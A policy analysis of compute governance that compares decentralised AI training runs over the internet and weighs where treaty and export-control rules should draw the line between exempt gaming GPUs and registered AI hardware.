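Google, like other companies that own several data centres, wants to combine them rather than use people's gaming computers, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run that draws 10 gigawatts spread over a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling this "distributed" training, because one organisation is in charge, and reserving "decentralised" for projects in which a community supplies the chips and nobody coordinates from the centre. Both use the same algorithms, so people with exempt hardware can also use every improvement that large companies fund and publish.

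### Training over the open internet

In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect presented INTELLECT-1, the first well-known language model that several contributors trained across continents. Its training combined DiLoCo with compression and ran on up to 14 servers of eight H100s each. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters, but Epoch AI estimated that it was only about as capable as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion parameters that had used a similar amount of computation.

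Covenant-72B is much larger. Participants didn't need permission to join, but each had to bring at least eight B200s, which rent for about $50 an hour according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. A validator program tested each contribution on small samples of data and rejected those that seemed useless or copied.

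Covenant-72B compares well with older models trained in data centres. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for LLaMA-2-70B. But LLaMA-2 came out in 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, describes Covenant-72B as the sort of model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

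Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The paper's "500 Mb/s" links probably ran at 500 megabytes a second, eight times as fast as the notation suggests. Each participant had to download about sixteen 2 GB updates, which would take about one minute at that speed but more than eight minutes at 500 megabits a second. At the slower speed, the chips would have been computing at most 70% of the time.

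Neither run is much help to somebody with a gaming card, because each participant needed enough memory to hold the entire model. At 16 bits per weight, a 72.7-billion-parameter model takes up about 145 GB, before counting the gradients and other working data that training adds. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB. Local steps solve the problem of slow links between copies of a model, but they don't reduce the size of each copy.

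### The run that used gaming cards

Agora, which Avraham and colleagues built at the company Pluralis Research, combines pipeline and data parallelism to get around the memory limit. Each participant holds only a few layers, so the model can be much larger than any one card's memory. The designers restricted the intermediate results to a small set of directions, which makes the results about a hundred times smaller and lets the pipeline work over the internet. Every 20 steps, participants who hold the same layers average only 5% of their weights, in the background. Faster machines receive more work, and the software routes around machines that go offline.

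Between May and June 2026, 330 machines from outside contributors helped Pluralis train a model with 8.6 billion parameters in this way. No more than about 60 took part at once. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and the run recovered even when many left at the same time.

Avraham and colleagues' description of the hardware as "predominantly consumer GPUs" is generous. Of the contributors' machines, 55% had gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or the RTX 5090. The rest had professional workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card. During the run, the share of gaming cards among the active machines fell from about half to 40%. The typical contributor also had 504 GB of system memory and a 703-megabit connection, which suggests a rack server more than a home computer. Pluralis ran the first and last parts of the model on its own machines, and those parts accounted for 30% of the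 combined speed.

The run processed 4.2 tokens (pieces of words) for each trillion operations that its chips could theoretically have performed, which is 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves with a similar model. The run's prediction error was slightly higher than that of a comparison run in a data centre. But both runs used the same compressed design, so the comparison shows only the effect of unreliable machines and links, not the effect of compression. The comparison run also stopped after 27,000 steps, while the public run continued to 60,000.

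Even so, this run is the best evidence so far that gaming cards can contribute usefully to joint training over the internet. But it was small. Its chips had a combined theoretical speed of about 40 H100s, and an ordinary data centre could have done the same job with about 25 H100s.

The company Macrocosmos trained Orion-100B in 2026. It has more parameters than any of the others, but training stopped after two days because of the cost. The model had seen only 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Covenant-72B had. Cruz presents it as a test of the system, and Macrocosmos has postponed using gaming cards. The test showed that a pipeline can split a model of that size between single chips in different data centres, but it was too short to show how good the finished model would have been.

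| | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips at one time | Gaming cards | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 112 H100s | none | computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | about 160 B200s | none | computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | about 105 mixed cards | about half of contributors' machines | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of theoretical speed |
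| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 A100s | none | 65% of the speed of chips in one place, not counting pauses |

The percentages in the last column measure different things. A chip can be busy 94.5% of the time and still contribute less to training per operation than it would in a data centre. The figure for Orion-100B excludes the pauses in which the machines merged their weights. With those pauses included, the system was about half as fast as chips in one place.

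### How far from the largest runs?

Covenant-72B is still the largest of these runs by training compute, the quantity on which thresholds are based. It used about one and a half times as much compute as GPT-3 and about a twentieth of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The run with gaming cards used a tenth as much as GPT-3. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest conventional runs, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for the largest internet runs.

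Epoch AI does not think that bandwidth holds these projects back. The compression methods could be combined further, and larger models suit slow links better, because in a pipeline the computation grows with the square of the model's width while the traffic grows only in proportion to it. The harder problem is finding enough chips. Pluralis counted only 612 different computers that tried to join its run. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins on people's own computers and peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If a training project could use all of that for 100 days, it would reach about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. This estimate is optimistic, because training is far harder to split into independent pieces than protein simulation.

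A single wealthy owner could use its own chips instead of relying on volunteers. Rahman (2026) modelled such developers in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and found that they could train above the proposed thresholds on small, separate sites at extra cost. Rahman therefore recommends that rules limit a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

These results also improve the estimate of the floor. The chips achieved about 20% of their theoretical speed on the parts of the Pluralis model that outside contributors helped to run. The earlier calculation assumed half that. At 20%, a million cards could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and about 39,000 cards could reach 10^25. A verifier that cares about the number of operations should use the 20% figure.

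A verifier that cares about what the model can do also has to allow for the learning lost with so many participants. If Epoch AI's factor of six for 10,000 participants is roughly right, the 20% falls to about 3% of the cards' theoretical speed. The original 10% lies between these two figures. Nobody has tested either figure with more than about a hundred chips of this kind, so a cautious verifier should not count on these losses for protection. An owner who gathered the cards in one building and connected them properly would presumably get more than 20%.

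### Work that needs less communication

All of these runs were pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training software makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the machines in such a run only generate attempts. Each needs a copy of the model but does not need to communicate with the others, and it can keep working with a version that is a few steps old while the new one downloads.

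That makes reinforcement learning much easier to spread over slow links. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights. But Prime Intellect started from an existing open model, and Kryś and colleagues cite a later test in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than that model. They add that the cause may have been a flaw in the training method rather than the slow links.

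This matters more for a compute limit than the modest result suggests, because somebody who starts from a published model can skip pre-training, and the remaining work is the kind that scattered chips do best. A rule that counts only pre-training compute would miss that work. A rule that counts all training compute would cover it on paper, but the verifier assumes that slow links keep exempt cards out of large-scale training, and that assumption is weakest for this kind of work.

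Running a finished model requires even less communication between chips. Each question is independent, so a thousand separate machines can answer a thousand users without exchanging data. Each machine still needs enough memory to hold the model, or has to split the layers with a few others. The slow links between gaming cards therefore offer some protection against secret pre-training but almost none against the use of leaked model weights.

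## Where should the line between exempt and registered hardware be drawn?

A registration rule could set its threshold for a single chip, a cluster, a training run or all the hardware one owner holds. Each choice leaves a gap, so several detailed proposals use more than one threshold.

### What to measure

A per-chip limit is the easiest to apply, because the manufacturer knows a chip's speed and memory before selling it. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for a US-China agreement, works roughly this way. It would regulate specialised AI chips, the factories that make them and the companies that buy and house them, but not phones or laptops. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending the plan, anyone whose device cost less than $40,000, the price of an H100, can be fairly sure it doesn't contain a chip of that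 type.

Such a limit doesn't depend on quantity, so ten thousand gaming cards in a warehouse are as exempt as one in a bedroom. Plan A argues that nobody could secretly gather enough consumer hardware to matter, estimating that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Smaller runs, however, need far fewer devices. At the efficiency of the Pluralis run, a 100-day training run would take about 390,000 gaming cards to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about 3,900 to reach 10^24 FLOP. Exempting gaming cards by kind is therefore much safer under a high training threshold than under a low one.

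A limit on the whole cluster exempts a person who owns one powerful chip but still covers a hall full of weak ones. But the rule has to define which chips count as one cluster, and separate sites that each stay below the limit may still work together over the internet.

A limit on the training run applies directly to the activity the regime is meant to control, whatever hardware is used. But a verifier can count a run's FLOP only on chips it already monitors, so the regime also needs a hardware limit. A training limit also doesn't cover improvements that take little training, such as better data or giving a finished model more time for each question.

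A limit on total holdings would count an owner's chips across all sites. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s (*But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Several owners who each stay within the limit could still pool their chips. The verifier would also need to know about holdings well below the limit to tell when someone's purchases had added up to more than eight.

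### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). Developers had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. According to Rahman's summary of the order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule for implementing it, owners also had to report clusters that had links faster than 300 gigabits a second and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s can perform that many operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

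Crossing this line with gaming cards would have taken about 480,000 RTX 5090s, all connected at data-centre speeds, so nobody would have done it by accident. The line could be that high because the order only required reports, but a ban on training needs a much lower one.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers think that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades.

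The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need its approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Dozens of those models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and many are freely available to download, so the coalition could not stop people from using them and could only try to stop large modifications.

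The hardware rule applies to what the draft calls a covered chip cluster, which is any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Every covered cluster would have to be in a facility that the government has declared to the coalition and that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Chips count as one networked cluster if they meet any of three tests:

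- They are physically in the same place.
- The links between the separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.
- Someone has networked them to work on the same task.

Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would be a covered cluster, but two, with exactly the speed of 16 H100s, would stay exempt.

An inspector can check the first test by walking through the building. The 25-gigabit test is harder to apply because it concerns the network, not the chip. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) treats it as unenforceable at the time of sale. MIRI's researchers chose 25 gigabits because AI hardware in data centres uses faster links, while almost no home has a connection that fast. But low-communication training can work with far less bandwidth. A household upload speed of 60 megabits a second is about 400 times slower than the limit.

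The joint-work test covers such training at any link speed, but it depends on what the chips are doing, and an inspector who finds one small site can't tell that by looking at the hardware. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this weakness. The draft had always forbidden joint training across small sites, but the owner of one site could deny taking part.

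### Seven days and two years

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly by calculating how long an exempt cluster would need to reach the training thresholds:

time = training threshold ÷ (speed of the cluster × fraction of that speed achieved)

The estimate assumes that the run uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and that the chips achieve half of their theoretical speed. These cancel out, so each H100 contributes its theoretical 16-bit speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Sixteen H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s, or 1.37 × 10^21 FLOP a day. They reach 10^22 FLOP after 7.3 days and 10^24 after two years.

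The paper concludes that people could reach the monitored range on undeclared chips, but that reaching the ban would be somewhat impractical. It doesn't apply the calculation to its third threshold, 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models. An exempt cluster would reach that threshold in 73 days, which is a much weaker barrier than the two years needed to reach the ban. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, the kind of work that slow links hinder least, so a few exempt sites working together could do the prohibited amount within a month.

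The same formula can be used to compare proposals with very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements. Besides the MIRI draft, two of them limit hardware speed: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both would require a licence for clusters above a certain speed and prohibit clusters above a hundred times that speed. For each proposal, the table shows how long the largest cluster exempt from registration or licensing would take to reach the proposal's own training thresholds, if it performed as well as Scher and colleagues assume.

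| Rule | Largest exempt cluster | Time to the threshold for reports, licences or monitoring | Time to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | about 100,000 H100s | 12 days (10^26 FLOP) | no ban |
| *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,000 H100s | 116 days (10^25 FLOP) | 32 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| *A Narrow Path* | about 100 H100s | 3 years (10^25 FLOP) | 320 years (10^27 FLOP) |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100s | 7 days (10^22 FLOP) | 2 years (10^24 FLOP) |

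MIRI's draft sets by far the lowest cluster limit, at 16 H100s, but it is strict because it bans much smaller training runs than the other two. An exempt cluster would reach the banned training size much sooner under MIRI's draft, so 16 H100s is a fairly generous allowance.

### The memory amendment

Until 2026, according to Rahman, who also works at MIRI, every proposed or enacted rule on reporting clusters measured their size by speed alone. Rahman found that some chips have so much memory for their speed that a cluster can stay below a speed limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s could. This helps anyone who wants to train across many small sites, because a model that doesn't fit on one site has to be split between sites, which is inefficient, or replaced with a smaller model trained for much longer than is useful.

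In April 2026, MIRI therefore added a second limit. A cluster is now covered if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or "accelerator memory", which the new text gives as 1,280 GB for 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this reduces the largest model one exempt site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. That works out to 14 bytes of memory per parameter, because training has to store much more than the weights.

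Rahman and MIRI agree that the amendment would force a violator to operate about five times as many sites, but their cost estimates differ. MIRI's April announcement estimated that the cost of a frontier-scale model would nearly double, while the May paper estimated an increase of roughly 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Both figures come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to much larger runs, so neither is precise. The number of sites probably matters more than the cost. A government could pay 50% more without much trouble, but every additional site needs equipment, maintenance and staff who might reveal the violation.

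Rahman's paper says that the amendment's memory limit makes violations expensive and complicated but not impossible. That is more accurate than MIRI's announcement, which describes the amendment as closing the loophole. Small sites can still work together, and the joint-work test is as hard to check as before.

### How many gaming cards is that?

The draft states its limits in H100s, and the equivalent number of gaming cards depends on how the rule measures speed. The table below shows the smallest number of cards that would exceed the limit, calculated from Nvidia's specifications.

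| What the rule compares | RTX 4090 (24 GB) | RTX 5090 (32 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed, with running totals in 32 bits | 96 | 76 |
| 16-bit speed, with running totals in 16 bits | 48 | 38 |
| 32-bit speed | 13 | 11 |
| Accelerator memory, if it includes the type on gaming cards | 54 | 41 |

The first two rows differ because of how graphics cards do matrix arithmetic. A chip multiplies many pairs of numbers and keeps a running total of the results. Training normally stores that total in 32 bits, which is more accurate than using fewer. An H100 is equally fast either way, but Nvidia's gaming cards run at half speed when the total has 32 bits. The same 76 cards therefore count as 16 H100s when the total has 32 bits and as 32 when it has fewer, although the multiplication uses 16-bit numbers in both cases.

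The draft tries to account for number formats by also stating the limit in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. An H100 scores 15,840 on either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic because it does 8-bit operations twice as fast. But the draft's formula specifies only the length of the input numbers, not of the running total, so it does not settle how to count a gaming card.

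The 32-bit row shows what would happen if a rule didn't name a number format. On 32-bit arithmetic, which graphics work uses heavily, an RTX 5090 is faster than an H100, and eleven 5090s are faster than sixteen H100s. These figures have little bearing on training large models, which mostly uses numbers with fewer bits, but people sometimes quote them online to argue that data-centre chips are hardly faster than gaming cards.

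The first row is the fairest measure for a verifier of what the cards can contribute to training. A rule based on the second row would be stricter with gaming cards than with data-centre chips of the same practical speed. That may be defensible as a safety margin, but the drafters should make that choice deliberately and not leave it to whoever reads the specifications.

### Which memory counts?

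The last row of the table depends on what counts as "accelerator memory", which the amended definition limits. Data-centre chips like the H100 use high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers stack in layers next to the processor. Gaming cards use GDDR, a cheaper type with lower bandwidth. "Accelerator memory" would normally mean any memory attached to the chip, but in the same announcement, MIRI describes the limit as 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory.

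Later papers differ on whether the amendment limits only high-bandwidth memory or all graphics card memory. Rahman's paper proposes a limit on high-bandwidth memory, and the users it would exempt include rendering farms, which use graphics cards with GDDR memory to produce images for films and advertising. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* refers to a limit of 1,280 GB of VRAM. VRAM is the usual term for the memory on a graphics card, so this limit would include gaming cards.

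Gaming cards have no high-bandwidth memory, so if the memory limit counts only that kind, the speed limit is the only one that applies to them. A cluster of 75 RTX 5090s would then be exempt, even though its 2,400 GB of memory is nearly twice what the amendment allows for data-centre chips. If all accelerator memory counts, a cluster could have at most 40 of the cards and remain exempt.

The broader reading fits the purpose of the amendment better. Rahman's argument is about how large a model a site can hold, and a gigabyte of GDDR holds as many parameters as a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory. GDDR is slower to read, which slows training but doesn't limit the size of the model. However, the broader reading would require a rendering studio with 54 older gaming cards to register them. A treaty could exempt such studios by name, which would at least make the gap visible.

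### What counts as an AI chip?

The rule must first establish whether gaming cards count as AI chips. The draft defines AI chips as specialised chips designed primarily for AI computations, and lists graphics processors as an example. It adds that the term may also cover hardware that was not designed for AI but can be "effectively" repurposed for it. A note in brackets leaves the precise definition to an annex that doesn't exist yet.

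Scher and colleagues prefer to rely on the total speed of a cluster because no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They say the coalition should monitor any cluster whose chips could train or run AI models and together exceed the limit. On that reading, gaming cards are exempt only when there are too few of them to exceed the limit. One card has about a fifth of the speed of an H100 and falls far below it, but 76 in one room are a covered cluster.

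The commentary does not fully settle the matter, because a cluster in the draft consists of AI chips and someone still has to decide which chips those are. One contributor to the version of the treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledged this in an online discussion, saying that the drafters had mostly left the question to the technical body that would implement the treaty. The contributor held only weak opinions about the answer, but expected desktop cards marketed for AI to count, and thought that banning the fastest consumer graphics cards would be tolerable if necessary, while banning ordinary laptops would not.

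The definition of an AI chip determines whether the draft treaty closes the consumer-chip loophole. Treaties normally leave technical definitions to an annex, and a fixed list of chips would soon be out of date. But if the technical body decided that gaming cards were not AI chips, somebody could put the 3,900 cards that suffice for a run of 10^24 FLOP in a single building without registering anything. A ban at that level works only if large collections of gaming cards count. American regulators faced a similar choice with export controls, and one of their criteria was whether the manufacturer had designed or marketed a chip for data centres.

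Including gaming cards creates a different problem, because the co-location test depends only on where the chips are. Read literally, it would cover a games studio with a fast card in each of 76 workstations. It might also cover a university computer room, a shop's stockroom or a large block of flats, since the draft's example of a cluster is three servers "residing in the same building". None of these owners is training a large model, and the cards in the flats don't even share an owner. MIRI's staff probably don't want this result. In discussing algorithmic research, Scher and colleagues write that monitoring consumer computers would certainly not be morally desirable. The annex could solve most of the problem by applying the co-location test to gaming cards only when they share an owner and are not in ordinary individual workstations, although each exception would give inspectors one more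 thing to check.

### Is sixteen too low?

The limit of 16 H100s has drawn criticism from people who accept the general approach. In an online discussion of the draft, one commenter calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known at the time. Since runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, the commenter thought the treaty could allow more. If better algorithms made training ten times as efficient and an exempt cluster were to stay about 50 years from the frontier, the limit could be around 64 H100s.

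MIRI's side replied that the two calculations start from different thresholds. The commenter wanted to prevent runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the draft bans runs 500 times smaller. The commenter had also used the H100's 16-bit speed, and 8-bit training would halve the time. Under the draft's assumptions, 64 H100s would reach the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in six months and the monitored range in less than two days. Anyone who accepts that threshold therefore has good reason to reject a limit of 64 H100s, and the underlying disagreement is about where the ban should start.

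MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends that ban mainly on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous superintelligence. MIRI's researchers compare this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. They also expect one or two years to pass before any agreement takes effect, during which each FLOP will yield more capability. They estimate that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

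This is a reasonable argument for caution, but the same uncertainty would also support 10^23 or 10^25, and MIRI says it is not tied to 10^24. The commenter's alternative includes a tenfold allowance for better algorithms, but Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, the allowance would last about two years. A limit of 64 H100s would give the 50 years of protection only if the treaty's restrictions on AI research worked well, and the draft's limit of 16 also depends on those restrictions.

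Yudkowsky and Soares would set the line lower. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls eight H100s clearly safe, and 16 are probably still safe for some time, according to a note to the treaty on the book's website. Scher and colleagues also mention eight as a possible revision. An exempt cluster of eight would need four years to reach the ban threshold, but still only 146 days to reach the limit on further training of existing models.

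### Can anyone enforce it?

The opposite criticism is that the limit is far below anything a verifier could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten, who did not examine gaming cards, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, because these need conspicuous cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 has cooling that looks like a hospital's or hotel's, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

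MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues write that sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and that they stopped at 16 partly because lower limits would be even less feasible. They argue that governments can do more within their own borders than satellites can, by requiring owners to report, examining sales records and questioning technicians who build data centres. They add that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and might be discovered before it finished.

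Raising the line to cluster sizes that satellites can detect would still leave the ban unenforceable. Under the draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and 1,000 would need twelve days. Exempting clusters of either size would permit the hardware needed for a violation and leave no time to notice one. The verifier would have to raise the training threshold as well, but MIRI's researchers chose to give ease of monitoring little weight when they set it.

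A limit has some use even if inspectors can't reliably detect violations. Most universities and companies will register if the law requires it, which shortens the list of unexplained chips. The limit also makes running an undeclared cluster above it an offence, so the authorities can act on an informant's report without first proving what the cluster was computing. But for clusters of between 16 and roughly 10,000 H100s, the regime would depend on honest declarations, paper records and informants.

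Arms control has a precedent for exempting what inspectors can't find. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Scher and colleagues cite it in support of a staged version of their rule, in which countries would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, sites above 10,000 within another 30 days, and smaller ones later. They acknowledge that this would give owners of small sites more time to hide them.

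### What would hobbyists lose?

Scher and colleagues expect the limit to affect very few private individuals. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a few old games consoles would not exceed their combined speed. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose limit is half as high, accept that "something would be lost". Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, and some people with interesting projects would have to do without them. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather hamper a few people with a limit that is too low than risk setting it too high, which they think could kill everyone.

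The argument that any risk of extinction outweighs any inconvenience supports a limit of four H100s, or even one, as well as it supports eight. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 16 for practical reasons, and those reasons justify the number better than the comparison with extinction does.

Reaching the limit with gaming cards also costs less than $500,000. At the launch price of $1,999, 76 RTX 5090s cost about $152,000, and the 41 that exceed the memory limit cost about $82,000. That is still far more than an ordinary hobbyist would spend, but a small business or a university department could afford it, and a line of this kind would mostly affect such owners.

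More people would reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents as chips became cheaper. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the price of a given amount of chip speed falls by 30% a year. If that continued, hardware at the limit would cost about $245,000 after two years and $120,000 after four. Rahman says the memory limit exempts standard eight-chip servers with 640 GB, which is true of servers with eight H100s. But a server with eight of the newer B200s has 1,440 GB and the speed of 18 H100s, so it already exceeds both limits. This fits the rule's purpose, since a faster chip does more training in the same time, but it means that a fixed limit will cover smaller and cheaper machines every year.

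The limit could also change. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could lower it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it. A university that was allowed to keep twelve H100s undeclared could therefore have to declare them the next day. The draft gives countries 120 days to bring existing clusters into declared facilities when the agreement begins, but it does not promise owners the same period after a later change. Adding that promise would make the verifier's job little harder in most cases, and it would partly answer critics who fear that thresholds will gradually fall.

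## What happened when export controls exempted gaming cards?

No government has yet run a compute verification regime, so US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of an exemption for consumer chips. Under these controls, companies need a licence to send powerful AI chips to China and certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, exempted most gaming cards that are fast enough for AI and attached conditions to the rest.

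### Designed or marketed for data centres

The controls began in October 2022. BIS then learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models, and a year later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened the rules. The 2023 version rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which MIRI's draft treaty also uses. The main limit is 4,800, and an H100 scores 15,840. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also need a licence if it has a high performance density, meaning a lot of processing performance for its size. BIS added the density test to stop buyers from matching restricted chips by combining a larger number of small data-centre chips.

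Most gaming cards don't have to pass that test. The rule leaves out any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that the manufacturer has not "designed or marketed" for data centres. It covers faster gaming cards, but exporters can usually send them to China without a licence if they notify BIS first.

| Exports to China under the 2023 rule | TPP below 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designed or marketed for data centres | licence, notice or neither, depending on TPP and density | licence |
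| Any other chip, such as a gaming card | no restriction under this rule | notice to BIS, which can demand a licence |

BIS tried to prevent the aggregation of small data-centre chips but not of gaming cards. It wanted to keep the controls from covering more and more chips outside data centres over time. It also seems to have doubted its wording, because in the same document it asked the public how to define these chips more specifically.

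BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* sets out the notice procedure as of November 2024. At least 25 days before shipping, the exporter tells BIS the card's TPP and density and supplies a data sheet or similar document showing how the manufacturer designed and marketed it. BIS then either confirms that the exporter can go ahead or requires a licence application. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same card to the same customer, up to the quantity and value it states, which the exporter can base on expected sales. BIS predicted about 3,000 notices a year, including some for weaker data-centre chips.

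This gives BIS a rough idea of how many of the fastest cards go to each customer, which no government has for gaming cards sold domestically. But reselling the cards inside China requires no new notice, so the information goes out of date as soon as the first customer does so.

The "designed or marketed" test is easy to apply because a company's own catalogue usually shows whether a chip meets it. But the test depends on what the manufacturer intended, not on what the buyer does. IAPS still advised BIS to keep it for now, because chip designers can adapt their products to any precise technical definition and IAPS knew of none that would remain effective. It hoped BIS would eventually find one.

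Technical limits can also catch chips that regulators didn't mean to cover. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that 13 of Intel's Xeon processors for data centres appeared to need a notice before export to China. These are general-purpose chips, not AI accelerators, and CSET couldn't tell whether BIS had meant to include them.

### Cards made to fit the limit

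Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300 if its running totals have 16 bits and about half that if they have 32. The export controls covered the card, so the higher figure evidently applies, at least for exports. MIRI's draft leaves open which figure to use.

The rules allowed Nvidia to keep selling the RTX 4090 in China after giving notice, but neither that card nor its successor, the RTX 5090, was officially available there, according to SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China*. For China, Nvidia instead made the RTX 4090D, which had fewer cores, and the RTX 5090D, which had lower AI performance. Based on Nvidia's ratings, their TPPs are about 4,700 and 4,750, both within 2% of the limit.

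Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* describes the newer card as nearly identical to the RTX 5090 apart from the AI restriction, so a gamer would hardly have noticed the difference. That is a good result for a rule meant to spare gamers. The restriction did much less to prevent aggregation, because it reduced the speed of each card but didn't limit how many a customer could buy.

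The United States seems to have tightened its restrictions again in 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* relayed a report from an industry forum that new American rules had stopped sales of the RTX 5090D. That August, Nvidia released the RTX 5090D V2, which had a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth but the same $2,299 price.

Nvidia marketed the V2 to gamers and animators, but AI companies bought it too. According to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, Chinese buyers who couldn't get Nvidia's better data-centre chips used the V2 instead, because its design was from the same generation and they could install it in large numbers. This is fairly direct evidence that businesses will use exempt cards for AI when better chips are hard to get, even after the manufacturer has weakened the cards twice.

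China then closed the loophole itself on 15 May 2026 by ending import permits for the V2, according to The Next Web, which cites the *Financial Times*. Peddie's *Second best not good enough, says China* adds that the customs authority gave Nvidia no advance notice. China has not published its reasons, but it had been telling its largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia's processors, on the grounds that Chinese ones were now as good for the same work.

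### An exemption for small orders

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS also tried an exemption by quantity. Its AI Diffusion Rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to most of the world but exempted small orders. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, this exception let limited amounts of compute go anywhere except to countries under an American arms embargo, which include China.

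Each recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) in a calendar year without a licence. A summary on JD Supra, a website for legal publications, lists the safeguards. The recipient had to sign a certification and tell BIS when it reached the yearly maximum. BIS had to be notified in advance of any shipment of at least 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). Companies with a parent in an embargoed country could not use the exception.

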